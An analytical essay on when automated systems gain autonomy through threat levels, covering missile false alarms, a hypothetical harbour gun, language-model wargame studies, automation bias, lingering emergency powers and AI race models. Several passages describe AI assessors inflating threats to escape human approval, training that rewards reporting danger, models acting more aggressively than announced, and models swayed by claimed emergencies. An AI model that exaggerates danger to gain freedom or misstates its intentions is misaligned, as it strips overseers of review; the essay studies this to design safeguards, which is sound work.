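The best protection is to loosen permission only in response to signs that are hard to fake, such as a raid that several types of sensor can track, rather than a single explosion, which is easy to stage. Setting permission separately for each type of target, as air defence does, also limits how much autonomy the system can gain from one faked sign.

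### What confirmation costs

Independent sensors offer the most reliable check. The American missile warning system uses satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars that detect the missile itself, so a cloud or a computer fault is unlikely to cause false alarms in both. But checking one sensor against the other means waiting for the second. According to Hart and Goldwater, an intercontinental missile's flight takes about 30 minutes, and radar first detects the missile several minutes after the satellites detect the launch.

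A missile launched from a submarine may arrive before anyone can check the warning. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a falling piece of rocket for a missile launched off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that the Pentagon woke Odom at four in the morning, and that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The assessment that November took six minutes, so a real missile would have landed before it was finished.

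The sensors must also be independent in practice. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a satellite network that never misses an attack gives a false alarm one day in 100. After an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 1 in 1,000. If a radar with the same error rate independently reports an attack, the chance rises to about 1 in 11. But if half of the satellites' false alarms come from a computer that feeds the same false picture to the radar display, the second report raises the chance only to about 1 in 500.

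Some protection requires money rather than time. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, it got a separate test site for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

A separate assessor addresses self-interest. Hart and Goldwater recommended that the people who decide whether the country is under attack should not be the ones who respond, although they found almost no formal study of the question. In June 1980, this separation required only a telephone call from Strategic Air Command to NORAD, which had detected nothing. But an assessor with no stake still needs evidence. The CIA was not seeking missiles of its own in 1960, yet its forecast of Soviet missiles was also too high. Better photographs led to a corrected estimate about four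 years after the first Soviet missile test.

The third remedy is to confirm the danger before anyone gains more freedom to act. Until June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. After that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors. This comparison seems to take about a minute, judging by the alarm of 1979, when officers noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds. NORAD's commander also had to determine that the country was under attack before anyone could go beyond basic precautions.

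A minute is too long to spend confirming a single drone, which at 40 metres a second covers the harbour gun's last two kilometres in 50 seconds. But the commander can take time to confirm a report before he orders red on the strength of it, while the gun keeps firing with the duty officer's approval. Suppose this takes an hour, in which ten contacts arrive. On the earlier figures, the delay causes 48 units of harm if the raid is real, while a mistaken red over 4,000 quiet contacts causes nearly 6,000. If an hour is enough to expose a false report, waiting causes less expected harm whenever the chance that the report is false exceeds about 1%.

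In the Gulf of Tonkin, seeking confirmation would have done even less harm. The destroyers had broken off the action, and the reprisal Washington was planning could have waited a day or two for the "complete evaluation" that Herrick wanted.

The Soviet Union took confirmation to an extreme in the 1980s with Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation. As the National Security Archive describes it, a few officers in a bunker could order a launch under conditions such as nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with their leaders. Sunlight on clouds could not produce those conditions, and an enemy could hardly fake them, but the system could not respond until bombs had fallen. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was still uneasy that it gave so few people the power to launch and automated so much of the process.

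## When an AI system helps to judge the threat

An AI system can supply the threat signal as well as act on it. If its assessment raises the threat level, and the higher level lets it act without approval, a false alarm also removes the human review that could have caught it. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, officers still had to evaluate the warnings before weapons could be launched.

### How an error removes its own check

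Suppose the harbour's commander installs a program that raises the level from amber to red whenever the gun's software classes three contacts as hostile within an hour. One evening, gulls follow the fishing fleet into port, about 150 an hour. At the error rate assumed earlier, the software wrongly classes 2% of them as hostile, or three an hour. At amber the duty officer must approve each shot, and he wrongly approves about one in four of these false alarms. If his mistakes are independent, he would approve all three shots about once in 64 such hours.

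But the program counts the software's classifications and not the officer's refusals, so it raises the threat level to red at the third gull. From then on the gun fires without his approval. Over the next three hours it shoots at about nine more gulls, and the program keeps the level at red because the log lists each one as a hostile contact. The officer's refusals would have shown that the software was misreading birds, but he can no longer refuse a shot, so by morning the log appears to record a raid that the gun repelled.

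If an AI system underestimates the threat, a human can still overrule it. Had the program mistaken drones for gulls, the harbour would have stayed at amber and the officer could have overruled the program, though perhaps too late.

The commander could insist on ordering red himself. That breaks the loop only if he has another source of information. If he receives only a message reporting three hostile contacts in an hour, he will probably order red too.

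### Mistakes, forgeries and rewards for alarm

The gulls cause an accidental error, which better sensors and more pictures of gulls would make rarer. An outsider can start the same loop on purpose by falsifying the program's inputs, for instance with three cheap drones or false reports in a data feed. Tests on past data offer little protection against such an attacker, who can look for cases the tests left out. The harbour needs several sources of information that the attacker can't falsify all at once.

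Training may also bias the system towards reporting danger. Suppose its developers train the assessment and the firing together and score the system on how many hostile drones it destroys. It destroys more at red, because it doesn't have to wait for the officer. Versions that report danger a little too readily therefore score higher, so training favours them even though nobody intended this. Extra sensors won't help, since the fault is in how the system reports what it detects. The developers would have to penalise wrong engagements and needless hours at red, or give the assessment to a different system.

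### Language models in simulated crises

Much of the experimental evidence on how AI systems respond to danger comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots, playing governments in invented crises. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each run, one model controlled all eight countries for 14 simulated days. Every day the countries chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers scored the actions for escalation, giving a step towards peace −2, posturing 4 and a nuclear strike 60.

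All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the course of a game. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2% of actions for the four models with safety training, and about 7% for GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results for 12 later models.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne ranked the actions on a scale where tactical nuclear use began at 450 and full nuclear war was 1,000. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, the models used tactical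 nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. Its median peak level per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, though the deadline games also had different storylines. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that "the existential framing and time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", but six turns later it chose a nuclear campaign.

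For a system that judges threats, the forecasts matter more than the attacks. GPT-5.2's forecasts of its opponents were on average 43 points too mild, Gemini's were 55 points too harsh, and Claude's were nearly right. A schedule tied to Gemini's forecasts would have loosened permissions too readily, while one tied to GPT-5.2's would have kept them strict for too long. The evidence therefore doesn't show that AI assessors generally exaggerate threats.

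The game is weak evidence that a model would exaggerate a danger to gain something when reporting to its own commander. Of Claude's actions in the middle of the scale, 70% were more aggressive than it had announced, so a model can misstate its intentions when this helps it win. But the game allowed bluffing, and the announcements went to an enemy.

### Models told of an emergency

A model might also relax its own limits when someone tells it that the danger is extreme. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models many versions of 151 scenarios, asked each version five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In some versions of the 76 scenarios about escalation, they added that the situation endangered the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response.

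These additions raised the share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, a Chinese model. The other five models showed no significant change. Because the sentences about survival and about a strike always appeared together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the danger from that of mentioning the weapon. Almost all the nuclear answers were threats, and actual use made up less than 2% of each model's answers.

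The models often gave different answers when the same question was run more than once. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a harbour set its threat level from a single run of such a model, the level would depend partly on chance.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country that could destroy its opponent with no risk of retaliation. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 chose to launch a nuclear strike in 90% of runs when its side was losing, and in none when the sides were level or its side was ahead. Launching was the only way to win from behind, so the model may simply have been following its instruction to win. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the position, so they showed little restraint that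 an emergency could weaken.

In a non-military setting, *Under Pressure* (2026) gave small models tasks with a constraint they could not honestly satisfy, then sent them a message in one of eight emotional tones. One message claimed that a system was down and that every minute was costing real users. The tone measurably changed the models' behaviour. However, the emergency message also asked for something that only had to pass the visible tests, so it combined urgency with an invitation to cut corners.

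Some models, but not all, become less restrained when they read that the danger is great. This gives an outsider another way to manipulate them, since a written claim of an emergency is much easier to fake than a raid. A harbour should therefore test whether its model changes its threat estimate when only the tone of a report changes.

### Problems with the simulations

The design of a game can cause some of the escalation. In Payne's simulation, each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the scale, never down. Two of the three full nuclear wars resulted from such accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and points out that the game tended to reward aggression with victory.

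Small changes to a model's instructions can affect its decisions as much as the crisis does. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the game designed by Rivera and colleagues with one small model. Asking it to consider de-escalation before each move cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut the score by 48%. Touchent found that when the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Developers can apparently reduce escalation easily, but a navy can learn little about a model from a test if the model will later run with different instructions.

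Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that these games provide data on language models and not on how people behave in crises. A navy needs data on models before it lets one set a threat level. Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because their training texts focus on threats and deterrence. If they are right, the tendency may well carry over from games to real assessments.

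None of these experiments involved real force, and the models may have known that. Touchent described the task as an academic simulation, whereas Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences. Such statements may not convince newer models, which sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. A model that suspects a test might behave more cautiously than it would in use, or more aggressively because nobody can get hurt. The models in the crisis experiments are also at least a generation behind those on sale in December 2026.

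The biggest gap in these experiments is that no model could gain permissions by raising the threat level. Researchers could fairly easily test whether this possibility affects a model's assessment. They could give a model the same sensor data twice, tell it in one case that a higher threat level would let it act alone, and compare the levels it reports.

### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

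If a commander has to confirm each change of level, the loop depends on how readily he accepts the system's assessment. Patriot crews had learned to trust their software, but they were few and their training was unusual. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

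People least familiar with AI changed their answer after AI advice about 19% of the time. The estimated rate peaked at 29% for people with moderate familiarity and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Some familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to rely on it. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so changing an answer was often correct.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are about 8% and 18%.

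The researchers counted both groups as rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials is about what we would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, so many of these people may have answered correctly before they received the advice.

The cadets' result suggests that training helps, although the two groups also differed in other ways. But if the harbour's program wrongly recommended red once a week and the commander, like the cadets, accepted 8% of those recommendations, he would still order about four mistaken reds a year. He might well do worse than the cadets, because he has no guide to check a threat level against. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. A commander who hears the same about his program may question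 it less, even if nobody has tested it on gulls.

### How AI could reduce false alarms

Keeping AI out of threat assessment is also risky, because people misread danger. The crew of the Vincennes did so despite correct data from their ship's combat system. A program can compare radar, cameras, transponder codes and flight schedules in a fraction of a second, while the officers in 1979 needed up to a minute to check their displays against the sensors.

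Combining sensors can protect harmless aircraft better than human review does. On the earlier figures, the gun's software wrongly classes 80 of 4,000 harmless contacts as hostile, and the officer's review reduces the number hit to 20. Suppose the software also requires a match from a camera that mistakes 5% of harmless contacts for drones. If the camera's errors are independent of the radar's, only four harmless contacts are classed as hostile, without any review by the officer. However, the gun will ignore any real drone that the camera fails to recognise.

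This is a strong argument for using AI to assess threats, but it depends on the sensors making different mistakes. If the radar and the camera both mistake gulls for drones, so that the camera repeats half of the radar's errors, 40 harmless contacts pass, twice as many as with only the radar and the officer.

The argument also doesn't require letting the program loosen its own limits. The LessWrong critique suggests AI systems that could veto or calm a human escalation but never start one. At the harbour, the program could lower the level from red to amber by itself, but only the commander could raise it. A false alarm would then free the gun only if the commander believed it. An enemy might try to make a real raid look harmless, so the commander would also need to be able to overrule the program when it lowers the level.

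### Keeping the assessor separate

Hart and Goldwater wanted the people who judge an attack to be separate from those who respond to it, and the same separation makes sense for machines. The program that assesses the threat should not control the gun or gain any freedom when the threat level rises, and its developers should not score it on how many drones are destroyed. It should not count the gun's own shots as evidence of an attack. It should also receive the officer's refusals. In the case of the gulls, those would probably have been enough to keep the harbour at amber.

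Two separate systems can still make the same mistakes if they run on the same model, were trained on the same mislabelled pictures or receive the same radar feed, or if one uses the other's summary instead of the original data. Running one model twice doesn't provide an independent check. The answers may differ by chance, as they did for Jensen and colleagues, but a forged report will distort both.

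Buying the second model from another company helps only sometimes. Jensen and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of their eight models. On escalation, 27 pairs gave significantly different patterns of answers, but no pair did on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer from every model was no. A navy that had compared two models only on escalation might have expected them to disagree on other subjects too.

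Two models that tend to answer differently can still make the same errors. A cautious model and an aggressive one can both mistake the same gull for a drone. The second system's value as a check depends on how often it is wrong when the first is wrong. If each misreads 2% of harmless contacts independently, both will misread the same contact about once in 2,500. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, this happens once in 100. The harbour can measure the overlap by giving both systems the same recordings, including faked ones, and comparing their mistakes. If the overlap is large, a telephone call to someone on the quay who can see the birds would be a better check than a third model.

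## Whether the stricter rules come back

A commander can loosen the limits on a gun's autonomy in a minute, and an approaching raid gives him a strong reason to do so. He is under much less pressure to tighten them when the raid ends, because it is hard to tell whether the danger has passed or only paused. The time he takes to restore the limits can matter more than how often he raises the alert level to red.

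### How slow resets add up

Suppose the harbour's rules are either strict or loose. While they are strict, the commander loosens them u times a year on average. While they are loose, he restores them at a rate of r a year, so a loose spell lasts 1/r years on average. Over a long period he must tighten the rules as often as he loosens them. If s is the share of time the rules are loose, then (1−s)·u = s·r, which gives

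**s = u / (u + r)**

If u is 1 and he restores the rules after a month on average (r = 12), the harbour spends about 8% of its time at the looser setting. If he takes two years (r = 0.5), it spends 67%, even though he becomes alarmed no more often. Halving the number of alarms would then reduce the share only to 50%, while restoring the rules after six months would reduce it to 33%.

A few very long spells can have the same effect. Suppose four in five spells last a month and the rest last five years. The average spell is then about 13 months, and the harbour is under the looser rules 52% of the time. The commander could still truthfully tell an inspector that he usually restores the stricter rules within a month.

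The formula doesn't determine how much looseness is too much, because that depends on how long the danger lasts. If real raids last a month, 8% is about right and anything beyond it is overhang. The looser rule should stay in place for two years if the danger lasts that long.

### National emergencies in the United States

In 1973 a Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in force, as the writer Becky Little recounts. The oldest was Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four. Under the act, any later emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump’s Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026).

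The National Emergencies Act has not kept emergencies short. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and June 2026. By 24 June 2026, presidents had ended 31 of them, Congress had ended one and five had lapsed. Another 47 were still in force, and the status of seven is unclear.

Leaving out those seven, the emergencies had run for a combined 860 years or so, and 37 of them had ended. That is one ending for every 23 years in force, or an r of about 0.043. A harbour with one alarm a year and resets that slow would be at red 96% of the time. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. At that pace, about 40 would be in force at any time if each lasted 23 years, compared with fewer than two if each lasted one year.

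The oldest emergency still in effect began in 1979 after the seizure of American hostages in Iran, who came home in January 1981. Another began in 2003 with an order to protect Iraqi assets. President Obama ended the order's substantive provisions in 2014 but left the emergency in place, and President Trump renewed it in May 2026.

Some of the endings also did not last. Presidents ended five emergencies over export controls, but a sixth has been in force since August 2001. President Biden ended Trump's emergency at the southern border on the day he took office, and Trump reinstated it on the day he returned. An emergency over the electricity grid lapsed after 2020, but Trump declared a new one in August 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

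Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or groups, and some of the dangers behind them, such as North Korea, have lasted. The average of 23 years therefore isn't a measure of neglect. But presidents have given little sign that they reconsider the danger before renewing an emergency. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the reason given in the latest notice for the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks: "the terrorist threat continues". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) reports that Trump extended an emergency over energy supply in January 2026 without further explanation.

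Emergencies with an obvious end have tended to finish sooner. President George W. Bush suspended wage rules for rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina and restored them eight weeks later. Obama never renewed the 2009 swine flu emergency. The COVID-19 emergency lasted three years, until Congress ended it about a month before Biden had planned to. Everyone can see when a hurricane is over, but a sanctioned government may stay hostile for decades, and a president who lifts the emergency loses a bargaining tool.

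Checks by other branches have rarely worked. The act originally let Congress end an emergency by a majority vote of both chambers. Diamond explains that the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs two-thirds majorities to overcome a veto. Both chambers voted to end the border emergency in 2019, and Trump vetoed the resolution. The act also tells Congress to consider each emergency every six months, but it has almost never done so, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

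Courts can limit what a president does under a state of emergency more easily than they can end the emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. A month later he renewed the trade emergency he had used to justify many of them.

### The ratchet thesis

The best-known version of this worry comes from the economist Robert Higgs, whose *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) argues that governments expand in a crisis and shrink afterwards, but not to the size they would otherwise have been, because the crisis leaves behind laws, agencies and a public that has grown used to them. The bank emergency fits this account. Roosevelt closed the banks under a law that Congress had passed in 1917 to control trade with wartime enemies, and the emergency he declared was still in force forty years later.

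Government spending fits this pattern less well. US federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 12% by 1948. Government also grew a great deal in Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, so growth after a crisis doesn't prove that the crisis caused it.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule object that the theory lacks a convincing mechanism. Officials who can loosen a rule can also tighten it, and American governments have given up many wartime powers. They are right that nothing makes the ratchet inevitable. But the list of emergencies suggests a mechanism for one kind of power, since the president has to declare the danger over and would lose the power by doing so.

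### An alert and a law that ended

On 24 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest level of readiness. It kept about an eighth of its B-52 bombers in the air at all times. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba. On 15 November, after American sailors and aircrews had watched the missiles leave, the command went back to DEFCON 3.

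The episode lasted 22 days. Photographs could confirm that the danger had ended, and senior leaders had clear authority to lower the alert level. The alert was also exhausting and expensive, so the Air Force had its own reasons to end it. These conditions may not carry over to autonomy. DEFCON sets how ready forces are and doesn't give anyone permission to launch. A higher alert also costs more to run, whereas a machine usually costs less when it acts alone than when it waits for a person, so its owner saves money by leaving it at the looser setting.

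The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, is a slower case. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the other two, along with a related power it had added in 2004. All three lapsed on 15 March 2020 because the House and the Senate had not agreed on a renewal in time. They came close in May, but Trump threatened a veto.

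The lapse is good evidence that an expiry date can work, because these powers ended when politicians failed to agree, whereas a national emergency continues if they don't. But the powers lasted more than 18 years, and by then losing them mattered less to the government. The National Security Agency had shut down the best-known programme under them, which collected records of Americans' phone calls, in 2019. Investigators could also keep using the old powers in cases they had opened before the deadline.

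### Partial returns

President Eisenhower gave some commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. They received detailed instructions in 1959. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who couldn't reach him might start a nuclear war on his own. Kennedy left the instructions in force. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that President Johnson narrowed the instructions in 1968 so that commanders would no longer answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

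Eisenhower had tied this permission to the possibility of a surprise attack, which never went away, so there was never a clear time to withdraw it. Secrecy also protected it, since few people outside the government knew it existed. The strict conditions for using it were the main safeguard. Kennedy restored some control in another way, by ordering that American nuclear weapons in Europe be fitted with locks that crews could not open without a code.

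Israel tightened its rules for air strikes in Gaza sooner, but only partly. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians. In earlier wars, officers could approve many strikes only if they expected no civilian to be hurt, and the military rarely accepted a risk to ten or more. From November 2023, after an international outcry, the military halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat, but the newspaper found that the rules were still far looser than before the war. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said its forces had followed the law.

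People decided on these strikes, so the case is more about what people were permitted to do than what a machine was. It shows how a partial reset can pass for a full one, because a limit of ten is stricter than 20 but still looser than the old limits. The Times also reported that the military used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to AI to help find new ones very quickly. Restoring the old limits would not by itself have given officers back the time they used to spend checking each target.

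### What became of the Patriot reforms

After the shootdowns of 2003, Hawley's team and the Defense Science Board urged the Army to give operators more control and to train them much better. The Army largely followed the first recommendation. Hawley's article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Weapon Safe replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, which had contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. The Army also added oversight of decisions to fire.

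The second reform mostly failed. Hawley's team and the Army's air defence school successfully demonstrated training built on repeated practice with hard cases. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the method. Routine transfers also kept moving soldiers out of their posts before they became expert. By 2017 training was not much longer, and Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

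The Army restored the requirement for consent more fully than the ability to give it well, because a new switch takes one purchase, while expertise takes years to build and competes with everything else an army has to do. Hawley warns that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. With the harbour's numbers, the gun hits 80 of 4,000 harmless contacts when it fires alone and 20 when a skilled officer reviews each shot. If the officer has become three times as likely to approve a wrong shot, the gun hits 60, so returning to amber prevents 20 of these hits instead of 60.

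One strict rule did last. According to Hawley, in 2017 the Air Force still kept the authority over Patriot's shots that it had taken after the second shootdown. The memory of the pilots' deaths helped keep that rule in place. Officers apparently try hardest to avoid repeating the last disaster, so they are slow to tighten the rules after a missed attack and slow to loosen them after a wrong engagement.

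### Whether anyone can still review the work

An AI system can make stricter rules hard to restore by changing the work around it. Suppose a network security centre has ten analysts who approve 1,000 of the system's actions a day, with nearly five minutes for each action. During an attack, the director lets the system act without approval. Over the next year, she moves eight of the analysts to other jobs, and the system's workload grows to 5,000 actions a day.

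If she then restores the approval rule, the two remaining analysts will have about 12 seconds to review each action. To get back to five minutes, she would have to hire 48 people or cut the system's work by 96%. She is more likely to keep the looser rule, or to restore the stricter one and let the analysts approve everything.

People can lose skills even when they stay in the job. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients examined without AI in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4% of those examined without AI in the three months after. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in workload or in the patients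 may explain some of the fall. The result is still a warning to any organisation that plans to have people take over again at short notice.

New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which a reviewer also has to do.

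Some organisations have brought people back. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting people again after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered. Klarna had unhappy customers to push it to change, and it was hiring for a common job. A navy would find it harder to replace officers who can tell a gull from a drone on a radar screen, and it would have no customers to complain when its system confused the two.

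These three cases show that the ability to review can decline, but none of them began with an emergency, so they don't show how often it declines after a threat has passed. Still, a decline could make itself worse. As review gets poorer, the threat level at which the gun should fire alone falls, which leaves the officer with less practice. A commander who applies the expected-loss rule correctly could therefore keep the harbour at red because his officer is out of practice, even though retraining the officer would be better.

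As a precaution, the officer can keep judging contacts while the gun fires by itself. He records what he would have decided, and someone compares his answers with the gun's results. This keeps him in practice without delaying any shots. The comparison also shows the commander whether the officer's review would still catch mistakes, which he needs to know before relying on it. The director of the security centre could do the same with a random sample of 100 actions a day, which would occupy one analyst.

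### What an expiry date can do

The national emergencies expire each year unless renewed, yet they last 23 years on average. That is equivalent to a 95.7% chance of renewal at each deadline. An expiry date therefore shortens the period of looser rules only if people sometimes fail to renew them, or if the deadlines come much more often.

The next figures assume one loosening per strict year and the same chance of renewal at every deadline.

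| Time limit | Chance of renewal | Average loose spell | Share of time loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 95.7% | 23 years | 96% |
| 1 year | 50% | 2 years | 67% |
| 30 days | 95.7% | 1.9 years | 66% |
| 30 days | 50% | 60 days | 14% |
| 72 hours | 95.7% | 70 days | 16% |
| 72 hours | 50% | 6 days | 2% |

Even with routine renewal, a 72-hour limit does far better than a yearly one. The figures probably overstate the benefit of short limits, though, because an officer who has to renew an order every three days may soon sign without thinking. That would push the chance of renewal above 95.7%. At 99.5%, the average spell under a 72-hour limit would be about 20 months.

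It also matters who has the power to renew. A president can continue an emergency alone, while renewing the Patriot Act's powers required both chambers to pass a bill and the president to sign it, or enough votes to override him. A bipartisan bill, the ARTICLE ONE Act, would end each emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. According to The Preamble, a House committee approved the bill unanimously in 2024, but the full House never voted on it. Under the bill, a divided Congress might let a necessary power lapse in the middle of a war.

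The harbour can avoid most of that risk, because its commander can order red again within minutes. He might renew the first 72-hour period himself but need the agreement of an officer outside the harbour for any later renewal. That officer should look for fresh evidence of danger beyond the gun's own log. Someone should also have the explicit job of declaring the danger over, so that an officer who does it is carrying out a duty rather than taking a personal risk. A company with a competitor clause needs such a person too. Anthropic's policy, for example, depends partly on the company's lead over its rivals, and somebody has to decide when that lead has changed.

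The order can still expire during a real raid. If the commander takes an hour to notice and ten contacts arrive in that time, the loss is 48 units, based on the earlier figures. At amber, the harbour recovers that loss over about 32 contacts on quiet days. A false expiry therefore does little harm where someone can quickly reverse it, provided the officers who return to reviewing each shot still know how.

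## What race models predict when a rival seems close

An AI company may loosen its rules when the threat it perceives is a competitor's progress. It fears coming second, and it can move faster by taking less care, for example by shortening its tests, weakening its safeguards or releasing a model early. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agreed that this would be better but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

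A rival company also reacts when safeguards are loosened, whereas letting the harbour gun fire on its own doesn't bring more drones. When a company cuts its tests to catch up, its rival sees a competitor moving faster, which raises the threat it perceives and gives it a reason to cut its own tests.

### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of this problem. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

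Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a team can overcome almost any difference in skill by dropping its precautions. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1−e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is ε·se/µ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and now runs an extra risk of ε in that case. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en).

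If all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. The leading team picks the highest safety, s = Δ/e, at which the second team would gain nothing by lowering its own safety to overtake it. The table gives the results for all three states of knowledge, where x is the winner's capability. Safety never exceeds 1, and the risk formulas hold only when µ is below the limit in the last column.

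| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster | Limit for µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | en |
| Only its own | x/(en−e+1) | 1 − nµ/((n+1)(en−e+1)) | en−e+1 |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) | e |

The formula s = Δ/e works like a permission schedule that treats a closer rival as a greater threat. With two teams and e = 1, a leader who is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. If the lead is only 0.1, the risk rises to 90%.

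The overall risk is the average of the risk over all the capabilities that two teams might have. When µ is above its limit and capabilities are public, the overall risk is e/µ − e²/(3µ²).

| Case | Nobody's capability known | Only its own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
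| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Reducing enmity between teams never makes the race more dangerous, and neither does making skill matter more. Extra teams usually add risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. For example, with skill weighted at µ = 4 and enmity at e = 0.5, the risk is about 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

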